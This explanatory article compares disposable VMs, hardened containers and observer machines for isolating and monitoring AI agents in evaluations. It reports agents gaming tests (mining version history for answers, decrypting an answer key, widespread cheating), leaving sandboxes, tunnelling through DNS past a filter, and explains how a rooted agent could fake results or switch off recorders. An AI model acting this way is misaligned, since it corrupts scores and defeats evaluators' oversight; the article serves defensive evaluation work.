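# Single-use virtual machines, hardened containers and separate observer machines for evaluating AI agents

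## What an isolation boundary has to do in an agent evaluation

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files and act on the results over many steps without a person approving each one. Governments, developers and independent researchers evaluate agents by giving them realistic tasks and scoring the outcome. Because nobody checks the agent's commands in advance, evaluators run them in an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, whose boundary should keep a bad command from harming anything outside. Evaluators can build that boundary in several ways, and the choice became more pressing in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found data leaving one of its testing systems.

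### One run from start to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can repair a Python project whose tests fail. The host is the evaluator's physical machine and its operating system. The kernel is the core of that operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file or send a network packet.

The harness is the program that controls the run. It passes the model's requests to the tools, returns the results and computes the score. Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI, is one such harness. According to AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing*, Inspect creates a separate environment for each task instance, copies the task's files into it, runs a setup script if the task has one, and removes the environment at the end.

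During the task, the model requests an action, such as listing a directory, and the harness runs the command inside the environment and returns the resulting text. The control channel is the connection that carries commands in and results out. In Inspect, it consists mainly of three functions, which execute a command, read a file and write a file.

Now the agent finds that the project needs a library the environment lacks, and it tries to install it from a public package index. The request is egress, or network traffic leaving the environment, and whether it gets through depends on a configuration file. The file that Inspect generates for Docker, a common container system, switches the network off. If the evaluator supplies a different file, that setting is lost, and Docker's default of allowing outbound internet access applies unless the new file changes it. Hawk is the evaluation platform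 of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. According to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*, a Hawk sandbox starts with no internet access, and the evaluator can then allow particular hosts, such as the two that serve Python packages. Thirty or forty commands later, the agent reports that the project works. The harness runs the tests, perhaps including some that the agent never saw, and records a score.

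The environment in this example could be a container or a virtual machine (VM). A container is a group of processes that run on the host's own kernel, which shows them only part of the machine. A VM is a computer imitated in software. The operating system and programs inside it are called the guest, and the guest has its own kernel. The hypervisor is the software that runs VMs and keeps them apart. Here, the term also covers the program that emulates their disks, network cards and other devices. When the package installer opens a file in a container, the system call goes to the host's kernel. In a VM, the call goes to the guest's kernel, and at most some reads and writes on a virtual disk reach the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* makes the same distinction for a product that gives each coding agent a microVM, which is a VM that has very few emulated devices, starts fast and exposes little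 code to the guest.

An escape means gaining access to the host or another environment by defeating the boundary. The trusted code is the software and firmware that must work correctly for the boundary to hold. It includes the host's kernel for a container and the hypervisor for a VM.

### Limiting the agent and watching it

An isolation boundary has to limit what the agent can reach and let evaluators see what the agent did. In the repair task, it has to keep the agent from reaching the evaluator's keys and passwords, the hidden tests, other runs on the same machine and most of the internet. The agent may be able to read some of these without escaping if someone shared a folder with the environment or left a key in its settings. Host-data exposure means the data and credentials of the host or its operator that the agent can read, whether or not it escapes.

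Evaluators need to see what the agent did because they can't tell from passing tests alone whether it fixed the bug, rewrote the tests, or downloaded the fix that the project's maintainers had already published. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes to make sure that cheating has not inflated the result. The quality of that review depends on the quality of the record.

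Containing an agent can conflict with monitoring it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, encountered this problem with Cowork, a desktop product that runs the agent's code inside a virtual machine (VM). *How we contain Claude across products* reports that corporate customers asked why their endpoint detection software, which watches a computer for signs of attack, could not monitor activity inside the VM. The isolation that contained the agent also blocked this software, and the whole VM appeared to the host as one opaque process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this differs from live monitoring.

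A recorder inside the guest can capture activity that the isolation boundary hides from outside, but an agent that gains full control of the guest can switch the recorder off or alter its files. A recorder outside the guest needs some path through the boundary, and the code that handles that path becomes part of the code that must be trusted.

Recording can also distort an evaluation's results. On Hawk's more restrictive microVM networks, each program start waits until the system has recorded it. METR's *Isolation Levels* reports that a loop starting one program after another on half a processor managed about 35 starts a second, compared with about 410 without the wait. The difference disappeared with 64 such loops running at once. An agent that runs long shell scripts under a time limit could score worse because of this delay alone.

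### Where the harness sits

Inspect stays outside the environment. It calls the model, receives a tool request and sends the resulting command in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) presents this separation as a security feature because everything inside begins with a command from outside, although a background process started by an earlier command can keep running between commands. The separation also lets METR keep the model credentials on Hawk with the trusted process that runs Inspect, and the sandbox holds neither a key to the model nor the address of the gateway to it. Hidden tests can be kept in a second container with no network connection, which the harness can reach through the cluster's management interface but the agent cannot reach over the network.

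An agent can still influence a harness that runs outside its sandbox. The agent may have shaped any text or data that comes back through the control channel, and AISI notes that a sandboxed agent could try to use injection attacks to reach Inspect's own Python code.

The other placement puts the whole agent program inside the boundary. Many agents in everyday use are complete products with their own loop, prompts and tools, so an evaluator who wants to measure the product has to run all of it. Inspect supports this too. AISI lists an extension for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, and its *Changelog* (2026) refers to "sandbox-bridged" agents. Part of the harness usually stays outside to start and score the run, but the loop that calls the model now runs inside, next to the code that the model writes, and needs a way to reach the model. In one such set-up, AISI placed a proxy between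 the agent and the model, so that the agent saw only dummy keys and substitute addresses.

Anthropic has tried running Cowork's agent loop both inside and outside the VM. The loop first ran inside, as an ordinary user with no sign that it was in a sandbox. This had a security advantage, because no process outside the VM had the authority to grant the agent an exception. But any failure during VM startup made Cowork unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop out and left code execution inside. Anthropic judged the loss of security minimal, since the VM still enforced the file and network limits on whatever the agent executed. *The evolution of agentic surfaces* reports that keeping everything in one container for Anthropic's hosted agents put the agent's code right beside the credentials and ended the run whenever the container died. The harness for those agents now runs separately and writes each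 model call, tool call and result to an append-only log, from which Anthropic can reconstruct the run.

The case for the outside placement is stronger for an evaluator than for a product company, because an evaluation is run to produce the log and the score. Inspect does have a "local" option that runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation, which may leave the log and the scoring code within the agent's reach. AISI's *Sandboxes* restricts this option to evaluations that already run inside another sandbox.

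### Tooling, host and network

AISI's sandboxing protocol classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools the model has and whether it can execute code. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host or compromising it. Network isolation controls what the model can contact, including the internet.

Tooling covers a gap that the other two leave. In Inspect, a tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, and the sandbox runs only the work that the tool explicitly sends to it. Removing a container's network access therefore has no effect on Inspect's web search tool, as AISI points out, or on any custom tool that contacts the internet directly. In the repair task, an agent in a container with no network could still find the published fix if the evaluator had left web search on.

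The 2025 toolkit came with three ways to build the environment. Docker Compose manages one or more containers on a single machine and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines and suits larger simulated environments that have to start and stop on demand. AISI recommends Proxmox, a platform for running virtual machines, for high-risk evaluations. Inspect has since added more options, including VMs managed by Vagrant and several commercial cloud sandboxes.

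The name of an option is not always enough to determine how strongly it isolates the host. A Kubernetes sandbox on Hawk may be an ordinary container, where the agent's system calls reach the kernel of the cluster machine it runs on. It may instead run under gVisor, a substitute kernel that runs as a normal program and handles the calls itself, or in a microVM with its own full kernel. The type of isolation depends on settings in the task, the evaluation and the installation, and METR warns users not to assume that gVisor is in use without checking the final configuration.

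### Three layouts

In the single-use VM layout, evaluators create a virtual machine from a known image (a stored copy of a complete system) for one run and destroy it afterwards. The agent's commands run in this guest, while the harness runs outside it, on the host or on another machine. The harness's control channel to the guest need not be a network connection. For example, the automation tool Ansible can execute commands and transfer files through a helper program in a Proxmox guest, as Ansible's *community.proxmox.proxmox_qemu_api connection* describes. The harness's own log is the main record of the run. Anything the guest recorded about itself is lost when the VM is destroyed, unless the harness copies it out first.

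A hardened container runs the agent's processes on the host's kernel and removes as much of their access as the task allows. Namespaces give the processes their own view of files, network and other processes. The processes run with reduced privileges and a mostly read-only file system, and a filter rejects system calls that the task should not need. The harness runs on the host, outside the container. The recorder can run there too, and it can capture much of what the agent does because every program start and file access inside the container passes through the host's kernel.

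The observer layout uses two virtual machines. One runs the agent, and the other, the observer machine, carries or records the agent's traffic and file operations, for example by serving as the agent's only route to the network or by providing the disk it works on. The recorder runs on the observer machine, where the agent has no processes, and the harness can run there or on the host. Hawk has a similar but lighter arrangement. Under its strict setting, on most of its runtimes, a sandbox reaches the hosts the evaluator has named through a proxy outside the sandbox, which logs the requests. Such a proxy can log traffic but not what the agent does to its own files.

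Evaluators can combine containers and VMs. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) needed to let agents break out of containers without endangering the machines that ran the test. They ran each container inside a VM and kept Inspect on the host, so an agent that escaped its container was still inside the VM.

### Accident, shortcut and attack

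How strong the boundary has to be depends on what the agent might do. An agent pursuing its task in good faith can cause damage by accident, for example by deleting the wrong directory, filling a disk, or flooding a server with requests. In August 2025, AISI still described accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary concern in agent evaluations. Sensible defaults and a disposable environment deal with most accidental damage.

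An agent that seeks shortcuts is trying to get a high score or finish a task, and it uses whatever it can reach. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Most shortcuts don't require the agent to escape, so stronger isolation does little to prevent them. It helps to keep answers and credentials out of the environment, restrict egress, and keep a record that reveals shortcuts.

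At the level of attack, the agent targets the boundary itself by looking for flaws in the trusted code, and it may also try to falsify the record. Marchand and colleagues assumed an agent of this kind that could already run commands in the container, had full administrator rights there in most tasks, and knew that its goal was to get out. The researchers assigned that goal in their tests. Outside a test, it could come from the model's own misaligned aims or from hostile instructions in something the agent read. The boundary has to withstand the same commands wherever the goal came from.

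The line between a shortcut and an attack is not sharp. Anthropic also reports that Claude models have left a sandbox just to complete a task, so an agent can escape while only trying to take a shortcut. The practical difference is that an attacker that finds no opening keeps looking, whereas an agent seeking a shortcut will often settle for the first opening that gets the task done.

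## The case for a fresh virtual machine for every run

An agent that repairs software has to install compilers and replace system packages, and it sometimes breaks things in the process. On Linux, much of this work requires root, the account with full administrator rights. If an evaluator withholds root, the agent may fail more because of missing permissions than because of the model's limits. But granting root on an ordinary computer gives the agent control of the entire machine. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) proposes giving the agent root on a virtual machine set aside for its project.

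The argument holds only if the guest contains nothing of value apart from the task, and control over power, memory, disks and recovery stays on the host, where the agent has no account. An agent that takes over the whole guest then gains only what the evaluator already gave it. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for Macs, likewise assumes that the agent is fully privileged inside the sandbox, regardless of whether hostile text or the model's own error turned it against its user. Evaluators who accept this assumption no longer have to predict which commands are dangerous.

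The table below condenses Nagashima's comparison of the VM with four other ways of giving an agent a Linux environment. Nagashima cautions that the comparison isn't a security ranking, because the strength of the boundary and the agent's authority behind it are separate matters.

| Environment | What separates agent and host | What the agent may do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated physical machine | Separate hardware | Anything, including use of local devices | Occupies a whole machine, and recovery must come from outside it |
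| Separate Linux account | File permissions on a shared kernel | Whatever the account allows, without root | An administrator must make system changes |
| Docker container | Namespaces, system-call filter and resource limits on a shared kernel | Depends on its user, privileges and mounted files | Access to Docker's privileged service can expose the host |
| Podman container | Much the same as Docker | Depends on the same settings | Running it without root complicates networking and resource limits |
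| VM | Its own kernel and virtual hardware | Root inside the guest | Boot time, memory and upkeep |

A physical machine is the closest alternative to a VM. It has no hypervisor to escape from, and Nagashima considers it a credible choice for anyone with spare hardware. But someone has to restore it from outside after each run, and it can't host two runs at once. With a VM, the host restores a clean state by deleting a file. Neither option limits what the agent does over the network or protects a key stored inside the machine.

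### One run, from image to deletion

Suppose the agent again has to repair a Python project whose tests fail, this time in a single-use VM. The evaluator starts by checking the base image. KVM-Agent, Nagashima's open-source implementation, compares its Ubuntu image with checksums that Ubuntu has signed. A checksum is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a system of the same name that runs agent jobs in microVMs. The system's program contains the expected fingerprints of its guest kernel and hypervisor, and it installs nothing if one differs. These checks show that a file is the one its publisher released, but the release may still have flaws.

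The host then lays an empty writable layer over the base image. The guest reads unchanged files from the base and writes its changes to the layer. Fifty runs can share one base because none of them can alter it. Tracekit Box uses two layers, one in memory over the system files and one on its own small disk over the task folder.

When it boots, the guest needs a few settings for the run, such as the run's name and limits. KVM-Agent supplies its initial configuration on a temporary disk, which the host disconnects and deletes after confirming that setup finished. In Tracekit Box, the guest reads the settings once over a channel that then closes. The guest also needs the task files. Tracekit Box copies the project without its version history or credential files, so the agent can't look up answers in the history.

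The agent works through the control channel until it reports that it has finished, and the harness then collects the result. Tracekit Box keeps every change to the task folder in one layer, so it can compute an exact patch without comparing whole disks. An evaluator could apply the patch in a second fresh VM and run the hidden tests there, so that the agent's VM never contains them.

The host then switches the machine off by ending the process that runs it. This doesn't depend on the guest, so it works even if the agent has disabled the normal shutdown. Tracekit Box does this after an hour by default, and can also pause a suspicious guest instead.

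Powering off the machine erases its memory but leaves the disk. The evaluator can delete the disk's writable layer or keep it for study, which takes little space because the layer holds only what the run changed. Tracekit Box keeps the layer with all changes outside the task folder in memory, so an evaluator who wants to examine the packages an agent installed has to copy them out before power-off or put that layer on a disk too.

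### Reaching into the guest

A control channel needs a way to carry messages and a program inside the guest that acts on them. SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote login, supplies both, and it works with existing tools and a full desktop guest. KVM-Agent creates a separate SSH key for each VM and keeps the private half on the host. But SSH normally requires a network card in the guest and a route to it that the network rules leave open. The host also has to verify that it has reached the right machine. KVM-Agent stores the guest's identity key for later connections, but its recovery tool has to accept the first key it receives as genuine.

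Instead of a login session, an evaluator can use a guest service, a small program that accepts a fixed set of requests, such as running a command or returning a file. Ansible can use one in a Proxmox guest. Tracekit Box adds its own to every image and starts it as the guest's first process. The evaluator then has one more program to maintain for each operating system.

A virtual socket, or vsock, only carries data between guest and host, and it needs no network card or network address. In Tracekit Box and SideKernel, a service in the guest listens on the vsock for commands. An evaluator can then remove the network card and still send commands, so an offline evaluation doesn't depend on correct firewall rules. This looks like the best choice for command-line tasks, while SSH remains convenient for a guest that people also want to log in to.

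None of these channels makes the answers reliable. An agent with root can replace the SSH server or the guest service and then fake any exit code, file listing or test result. A false result can corrupt the score, and, as AISI has also noted, a malformed one can be used to attack the harness. Ghosh therefore treats even the guest service as hostile. The host caps each message at one mebibyte, parses it strictly, checks every file path itself and records as fact only what passed through its own code. KVM-Agent quarantines retrieved files on the host, and Nagashima notes that terminal output needs scrutiny too.

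Handling data from the guest safely is hard, even for a developer who sets out to do it. Ghosh tested 15 parts of Tracekit Box with automatically generated input, found nine faults and has since fixed them all. Six were in the proxy that handles network requests. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the log showed the right one. None of the nine let the guest run code on the host, but a harness that unpacks archives or parses test reports from the guest could contain the same kinds of mistake.

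### What deletion can and cannot undo

Deleting the virtual machine after each run prevents the agent in the next run from finding leftover notes, cached answers or background processes. Every run starts from the same disk, so a difference between two scores is less likely to come from something an earlier run left behind. Recovery is also simple, because nobody has to work out what a wrecked or compromised machine still contains. Deletion doesn't strengthen the VM boundary, which would be just as strong if evaluators reused one machine.

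Avina, Hariprasad and Chaudhary (2025), in *pokiSEC*, break down the risk in a related setting, where analysts run malware in disposable Windows guests. If $E$ is the event that a sample compromises the host, then

$$\Pr[E] = \Pr[\text{escape}] \cdot \Pr[\text{reach} \mid \text{escape}] \cdot \Pr[\text{persist} \mid \text{escape}, \text{reach}].$$

Here "reach" means affecting the host or neighbouring networks after an escape, and "persist" means surviving the teardown. Single use mainly lowers the last factor. Avina and colleagues use the formula to organise the problem and put no measured values into it. It fits agents imperfectly, because an agent that copies data from a neighbouring machine does damage even if nothing survives the teardown. In a simple test, they ran a harmless antivirus test string in the guest, stopped the system, started it again and found no trace. This confirms the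 ordinary case, but the test included nothing designed to survive.

Some disposable designs give up part of this benefit for convenience. KVM-Agent's VMs are replaceable but normally last for a whole project. SideKernel starts a fresh microVM for each session, but a command inside the guest saves installed packages and settings for later sessions. Developers want this feature, but an evaluator should switch it off.

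Repeating the same setup procedure does not guarantee the same starting state. KVM-Agent's installers fetch current software versions, so two guests built a month apart will differ. An evaluator can build the image once, store it and publish its fingerprint with the results. Packages that the agent downloads during the run can still change over time.

Deleting the VM doesn't affect anything that has left it. A token the agent copied elsewhere stays valid, and Nagashima advises users to revoke or replace every credential used in a guest they suspect. Messages the agent sent, packages it published and accounts it created on other people's servers also remain. It makes sense to issue a token for each run that covers only what the task needs and expires at about the time the host deletes the VM.

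### Starting many machines from one saved memory state

Booting a VM and loading its tools can take too long to repeat for hundreds of runs. Some platforms therefore set up one VM, save its memory, device state and processor registers, and start later VMs from this snapshot. Unlike a disk image, the snapshot captures a machine that is already running, including its unfinished work and open connections.

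Brooker (2022), one of the engineers behind the microVM hypervisor Firecracker, points out that such clones can be too alike. A random-number generator computes each number from its internal state, so two clones that resume with the same state can produce the same "random" numbers. Many systems label database records with long random identifiers, assuming that no two machines will generate the same one, and clones can break that assumption. *#snapsafety*, a FOSDEM talk from 2024, identifies duplicate network addresses as another problem. According to documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS), all VMs started from the same snapshot share any secrets that a program generated before the snapshot. AWS also warns that old network connections may need re-establishing.

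Virtual machines cloned from the same saved state can produce the same random numbers. Suppose the task is to train a small classifier, and the evaluator saves a machine while a Python session with its own random-number generator is running, then makes 50 clones. All 50 might split the data the same way, and the evaluator would treat partly identical measurements as independent. The transcripts would still differ, because the model's own sampling usually happens on another computer, so the evaluator might not notice the repeated splits. If the clones also share a login key, an agent that reads it in one clone has the key to the others.

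Hypervisors can signal to a guest that it is a clone through the VM generation ID, a 128-bit random number that changes when the machine starts from a snapshot. Linux responds by reseeding the kernel's random number generator. Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, noted that this left every other generator and stored identifier unchanged. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* describes the same limit. The project tries to prevent stale state in the kernel's interfaces, but some applications keep their own random pools. AWS recommends creating anything that must be unique after the new VM starts and using cryptographic generators that draw on the kernel. An older edition of Firecracker's documentation listed snapshots as a preview feature for this reason and advised against using them in production unless another mechanism guaranteed that guests were unique.

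An evaluator can reduce the problem by taking the memory snapshot before any task program starts, or avoid it by booting from disk every time, as Tracekit Box does. A small microVM boots in a fraction of a second, so a snapshot is mainly useful when the tools are slow to load. Evaluators who want identical random numbers in every run should set the seed explicitly and record it.

### Three designs and how much the host decides

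KVM-Agent leaves the guest's internet connection on by default. Nagashima says agents need it to fetch software and data. The guest's firewall blocks private network addresses, but an agent with root can remove it because it runs inside the guest. Users who need a restriction to hold even if the guest is compromised have to enforce it from the host, which KVM-Agent permits but doesn't set up.

Nagashima assumes that the user is trustworthy and that the physical machine, its firmware, the host's kernel, KVM (the part of Linux that runs VMs on the processor's own hardware support), QEMU (which emulates the devices) and the management tools all work correctly. KVM-Agent limits the routes to the host by sharing no host folders and giving the guest no physical devices. However, the agent program runs inside the guest with working tokens for the model service and perhaps for a code repository.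 Nagashima accepts that a takeover exposes these tokens and the project, and recommends the design for research where keeping source code confidential is not a main requirement.

Nagashima's team has used KVM-Agent in four projects and found the upkeep manageable, but has not yet tested its host and network controls against a fully compromised guest. KVM-Agent gives evaluators a good model for granting an agent root access while keeping administration outside the guest, but its default network is too open for tasks whose answers are online.

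Tracekit Box, by contrast, gives its microVM no network card, and everything that enters or leaves crosses a virtual socket to the host. A separate program on the host, the signer, decides whether to allow each command sent in, each outbound connection and each changed file, and it signs a record of each decision. When the agent tries to reach the Python package index, a proxy on the host looks up the name, refuses private and cloud-management addresses, and connects only if the signer allows it. A request for a host that isn't on the evaluator's list waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it.

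The host looks up domain names, so the guest makes no DNS queries. Ghosh cites an incident that OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent used such queries to get past a network filter and reach an outside chatbot. Credentials also stay on the host. The agent sees a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to the site the key belongs to. If the signer stops answering, the host blocks new commands and connections.

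The evidence for Tracekit Box comes from its developer, who reports that it passed 13 scripted end-to-end checks on real hardware, each covering one representative case of a guarantee. Nobody has yet reported putting a capable agent inside and telling it to escape, which is the test an evaluator would most like to see. The October 2026 version also runs Firecracker without the jailer, a wrapper that confines the hypervisor process before the guest boots. In addition, the signer doesn't record every command. If the agent runs a script that starts a hundred programs, the record contains only the one command and whatever those programs did at the exits.

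A third design predates today's agents and blocks all network access while the code runs. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, paid research teams to build software that detects hidden backdoors in AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to run this software on models the teams weren't allowed to see. As Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, this meant running somewhat untrusted code on government computers. Agent evaluators face a similar problem, since they must run unvetted code while keeping test data secret.

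Each team submitted its software as a container. Policy allowed no incoming connections, so NIST's harness checked for new submissions about every ten minutes. It assigned a VM, copied the container in and ran it with the internet-facing network disabled. It then copied the results to permanent storage and released the VM. The container let each team choose its own libraries, while the VM isolated the software. Disabling the network protected the withheld models as well as the host, because a submission had no direct way to send the models out.

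Two features of NIST's setup don't carry over easily to agents. NIST didn't inspect the submissions but required a named contact at each team's institution, and no such person is responsible for what an agent does. NIST also returned logs and plots to the teams, so withheld data could still have leaked through them. Reese and colleagues require complete isolation between executions, and a harness built on the same plan should restore the VM from a clean image for each run, because releasing a machine doesn't necessarily erase its disk.

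### What fifty concurrent runs cost

Starting a new virtual machine for every run was expensive for many years. Firecracker, which Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) presented in *Firecracker*, lowered the cost. Amazon built it for serverless computing, where customers upload short programs and the provider runs huge numbers of them on shared machines. According to AWS, the original version gave the guest only a network card, a disk and a one-button keyboard for resetting it, and did not emulate a PC's BIOS.

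AWS gives Firecracker's boot time as under 125 milliseconds. Colyer's (2020) summary of the *Firecracker* paper reports about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the request to start the machine, and about 3 MB of memory overhead per VM, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. When the developers launched 50 VMs at once, 99 per cent were up within about 146 milliseconds, according to Lin's notes on the paper. Avina and colleagues measured about 25 seconds for Windows 11 under QEMU on a single Apple laptop. Most of that gap is probably due to the guest systems, because Firecracker was booting a stripped-down Linux and QEMU a complete desktop.

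Suppose an evaluator runs the Python repair task 50 times at once. Each microVM gets 2 GiB of memory, the default in Tracekit Box, and each desktop guest gets 8 GiB. The microVM base image takes 1 GB, the desktop base image takes 10 GB, and each run writes 1 GB of changes. Apart from the overhead, boot times and the 10 GB image, these figures are illustrative assumptions.

| For 50 runs | MicroVM with minimal Linux | QEMU with a full desktop |
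|---|---|---|
| Memory for the guests | 100 GiB | 400 GiB |
| Hypervisor overhead | 0.15 GB | 6.6 GB |
| Boot time | about 0.15 seconds | 25 seconds or more |
| Disk, with one shared base | 51 GB | 60 GB |
| Disk, with a full copy per run | 100 GB | 550 GB |

The guests use far more memory than the overhead in either column. QEMU's extra 131 MB would double the footprint of the 128 MB machines that serverless platforms run, but it adds under 2 per cent to an 8 GiB desktop. A full VM's 25-second boot is 1.4 per cent of a half-hour run, so an evaluator with long tasks loses little time by choosing one. A microVM's speed matters mostly when runs last seconds or number in the tens of thousands.

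Disk access may take longer than booting. According to Lin's notes, Firecracker handles about 13,000 4 KB reads a second, or roughly 53 MB/s. At that rate, reading 1 GB of small library files for a project would take about 19 seconds, more than a hundred times the boot time. The measurements date from 2020, so an evaluator should repeat them on current hardware.

A virtual machine slows computation only slightly. Nagashima cites two independent studies in which a KVM guest compiled the Linux kernel at 95.9 per cent of the bare machine's speed and ran a scientific benchmark with 6 per cent overhead. At 95.9 per cent speed, a ten-minute build takes about 26 seconds longer. Neither study tested KVM-Agent itself.

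Evaluators can use less hardware by assigning VMs more memory and processors than the host has. Firecracker allocates memory only when the guest touches it and lets virtual processors outnumber real ones, which suits agents that spend much of their time waiting for a model's reply. But if 50 agents start compiling together, each one slows down, and some may run out of time because the host is overloaded. NIST instead reserved ten processor cores and 128 GB of memory for each TrojAI VM. Writable disk layers carry a similar risk. Fifty layers limited to 40 GB each can grow to 2 TB, and if the host has less, a few agents that fill their disks can stop all the others.

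### Graphics processors and other operating systems

Most agent tasks don't need a graphics processor (GPU) in the guest, because the model runs elsewhere and only its commands reach the guest. The exceptions are tasks in which the agent trains or runs a model. According to AWS's description, Firecracker doesn't support accelerators or direct access to hardware. Tracekit Box has no GPU support either, and KVM-Agent can run models inside the guest only on the CPU.

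NIST used passthrough, which gives one VM direct control of one physical GPU. Its server had six GPUs at first and later only four, which were more powerful. Fifty GPU runs would have needed nine rounds on the first configuration and thirteen on the second. Passthrough also gives the agent a real device to attack, so Nagashima leaves it out of KVM-Agent. Deleting the VM's disk does not affect the GPU, so the evaluator has to reset it separately between runs.

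A container shares its host's kernel, so the case for a VM is stronger when an evaluation needs a different operating system. Hypervisors differ in which systems they can run. Northflank, a cloud company that mainly uses the microVM hypervisor Cloud Hypervisor, lists Linux and the small research system OSv as guests for the rival Firecracker, and says Cloud Hypervisor also supports Windows. The pokiSEC system runs Windows under QEMU on both x86 and ARM processors. For macOS, Prasakis mentions CUA, a sandbox for agents that operate a graphical desktop, which is heavy because it boots complete macOS machines. An evaluator testing an agent on Windows administration or desktop software will therefore face roughly the overheads in the right-hand column of the table.

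## The case for a hardened container on the host's kernel

Most agent tasks run on Linux and need nothing unusual from its kernel. Using a separate kernel for each of several thousand runs takes memory, time and upkeep, and evaluators who prefer containers doubt that it helps much. They expect agents to delete the wrong directory, start too many processes or hunt for an answer key, and none of these is an attack on the kernel. A container with sensible settings limits the first two about as well as a VM does, and neither stops an agent from finding an answer key that someone left within its reach.

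AISI's toolkit fits this reasoning, with containers for everyday work and VMs for high-risk evaluations. AISI intends the responsible senior staff and technical leads to choose between them case by case. It has helped METR, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation adopt the toolkit. Apollo retired its own evaluation framework after trying Inspect for three months. According to AISI, Apollo listed secure sandboxes among the features that would have taken it months to build. These adoptions show that the tools are practical, but they are weak evidence about how the containers would hold up under attack.

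The argument also gets weaker as agents get better at attacking systems. In August 2025, AISI named accidental damage as its main concern, but added that it was increasingly running evaluations in which agents deliberately try to escape. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative security study, cites an AISI experiment whose best run completed 22 of the 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network, with performance still rising as the researchers allowed more computation. Attacking a network differs from escaping a container, but an evaluator can't safely assume that a current agent lacks the skill to look for a way out. The argument is strongest for tasks like the Python repair, which give the agent little reason to attack the kernel.

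### What each layer blocks

The kernel applies a container's restrictions separately. An evaluator can switch each one on or off, so two containers built from the same image can differ greatly in how well they confine an agent.

Namespaces control what the agent can see. In its own process namespace, the agent sees only the processes in its container and can't stop the harness or another run. A network namespace gives it separate network interfaces, and if the only one is loopback, the agent is offline. Namespaces do little to reduce how much kernel code the agent's system calls can reach.

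User mapping translates user IDs, so the agent can be root inside the container while the host treats it as an ordinary user who owns nothing important. In rootless operation, an ordinary user also starts the container, so it doesn't depend on a service with full rights. An agent that escapes through a bug in the container software then has only that user's permissions, which is still serious if the user keeps login keys in the same account. A kernel flaw could give the agent full control despite the mapping. The mapping also adds a risk, because a process that is root in its own user namespace can reach some kernel code that Linux otherwise reserves for the real root.

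Linux divides root's powers into about forty capabilities, such as loading kernel modules or changing who owns a file. A process without a capability can't use that power, even if it runs as root. The no-new-privileges setting stops programs such as sudo from giving the agent more privileges.

Linux's system-call filter, seccomp, checks each call before the kernel acts on it. This layer reduces the exposed kernel code more than the others do, since an agent can't trigger a flaw in a call that the filter blocks. But the filter can check only a call's number and simple arguments. It can't read the file name that an argument points to, so it can't allow access to one file and block access to another.

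The two common mandatory access control systems, AppArmor and SELinux, let an administrator set rules about which files and operations a program may use, and the kernel enforces them even against root. If someone mounts a sensitive host folder into the container by mistake, such a rule can still keep the agent from reading it.

A read-only file system lets the agent write only in the folders the evaluator leaves open. In the repair task, the agent can't replace the installed test runner with one that always reports success, although it can still edit the tests inside the project. Resource limits cap memory, processor time and the number of processes so that a runaway script can't freeze the other 49 runs on the machine, but disk space needs its own quota.

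All these layers depend on the kernel they protect, so a serious flaw in a system call that the filter permits can defeat the other layers at once.

### A rootless Podman configuration, line by line

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a container for coding assistants on a developer's laptop. The container runs under Podman, which needs no permanent root service. The right-hand column below lists how each setting would affect an evaluation.

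| Setting | Effect | What remains, or what breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Rootless Podman | An ordinary user starts the container | The agent still makes calls to the host's kernel |
| `crun` | Sets up the restrictions and starts the first process | A flaw in this program could weaken the boundary |
| `pasta` | Connects the container to the network without root | It carries traffic, so something else must filter it |
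| User 1001, with user mapping | The agent isn't root even inside the container | The agent can't install system packages |
| `--read-only` | The agent can't alter the installed system | The project folder has to stay writable |
| `--cap-drop=ALL` | Removes every capability | Many installers fail even if the evaluator restores root |
| `--security-opt=no-new-privileges` | Disables sudo and similar programs | Tasks that expect sudo fail |
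| `--pids-limit=200` | Allows 200 processes and threads | Heavily parallel programs can hit the limit |
| Fixed memory and processor budget | Protects the rest of the machine | Large builds may run out of memory or time |

It is easy to set the process limit too low because Linux counts threads towards it. On a 64-core machine, four processes using a numerical library that starts one thread per core would exceed a limit of 200. An agent might then spend much of its run diagnosing a fault that the evaluator caused.

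Winninger's list contains no system-call filter or mandatory access control. Podman applies a default system-call filter unless the user disables it, so one is probably active. Protection from SELinux or AppArmor, however, depends on the host's Linux distribution. An evaluator who copies the configuration should set both explicitly, because the same command may otherwise give different protection on another machine.

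Some important controls lie outside the container. The host's firewall identifies the agent's traffic by its user ID and forces it through a proxy that permits only listed sites. The agent can't remove these rules from inside the container, whereas it could remove the guest firewall's rules in KVM-Agent. The host's code repository is read-only to the agent, which works on a copy, and the user fetches the finished changes by hand. But the permitted sites include GitHub, where the agent could find a published fix, so an evaluator would need a shorter list.

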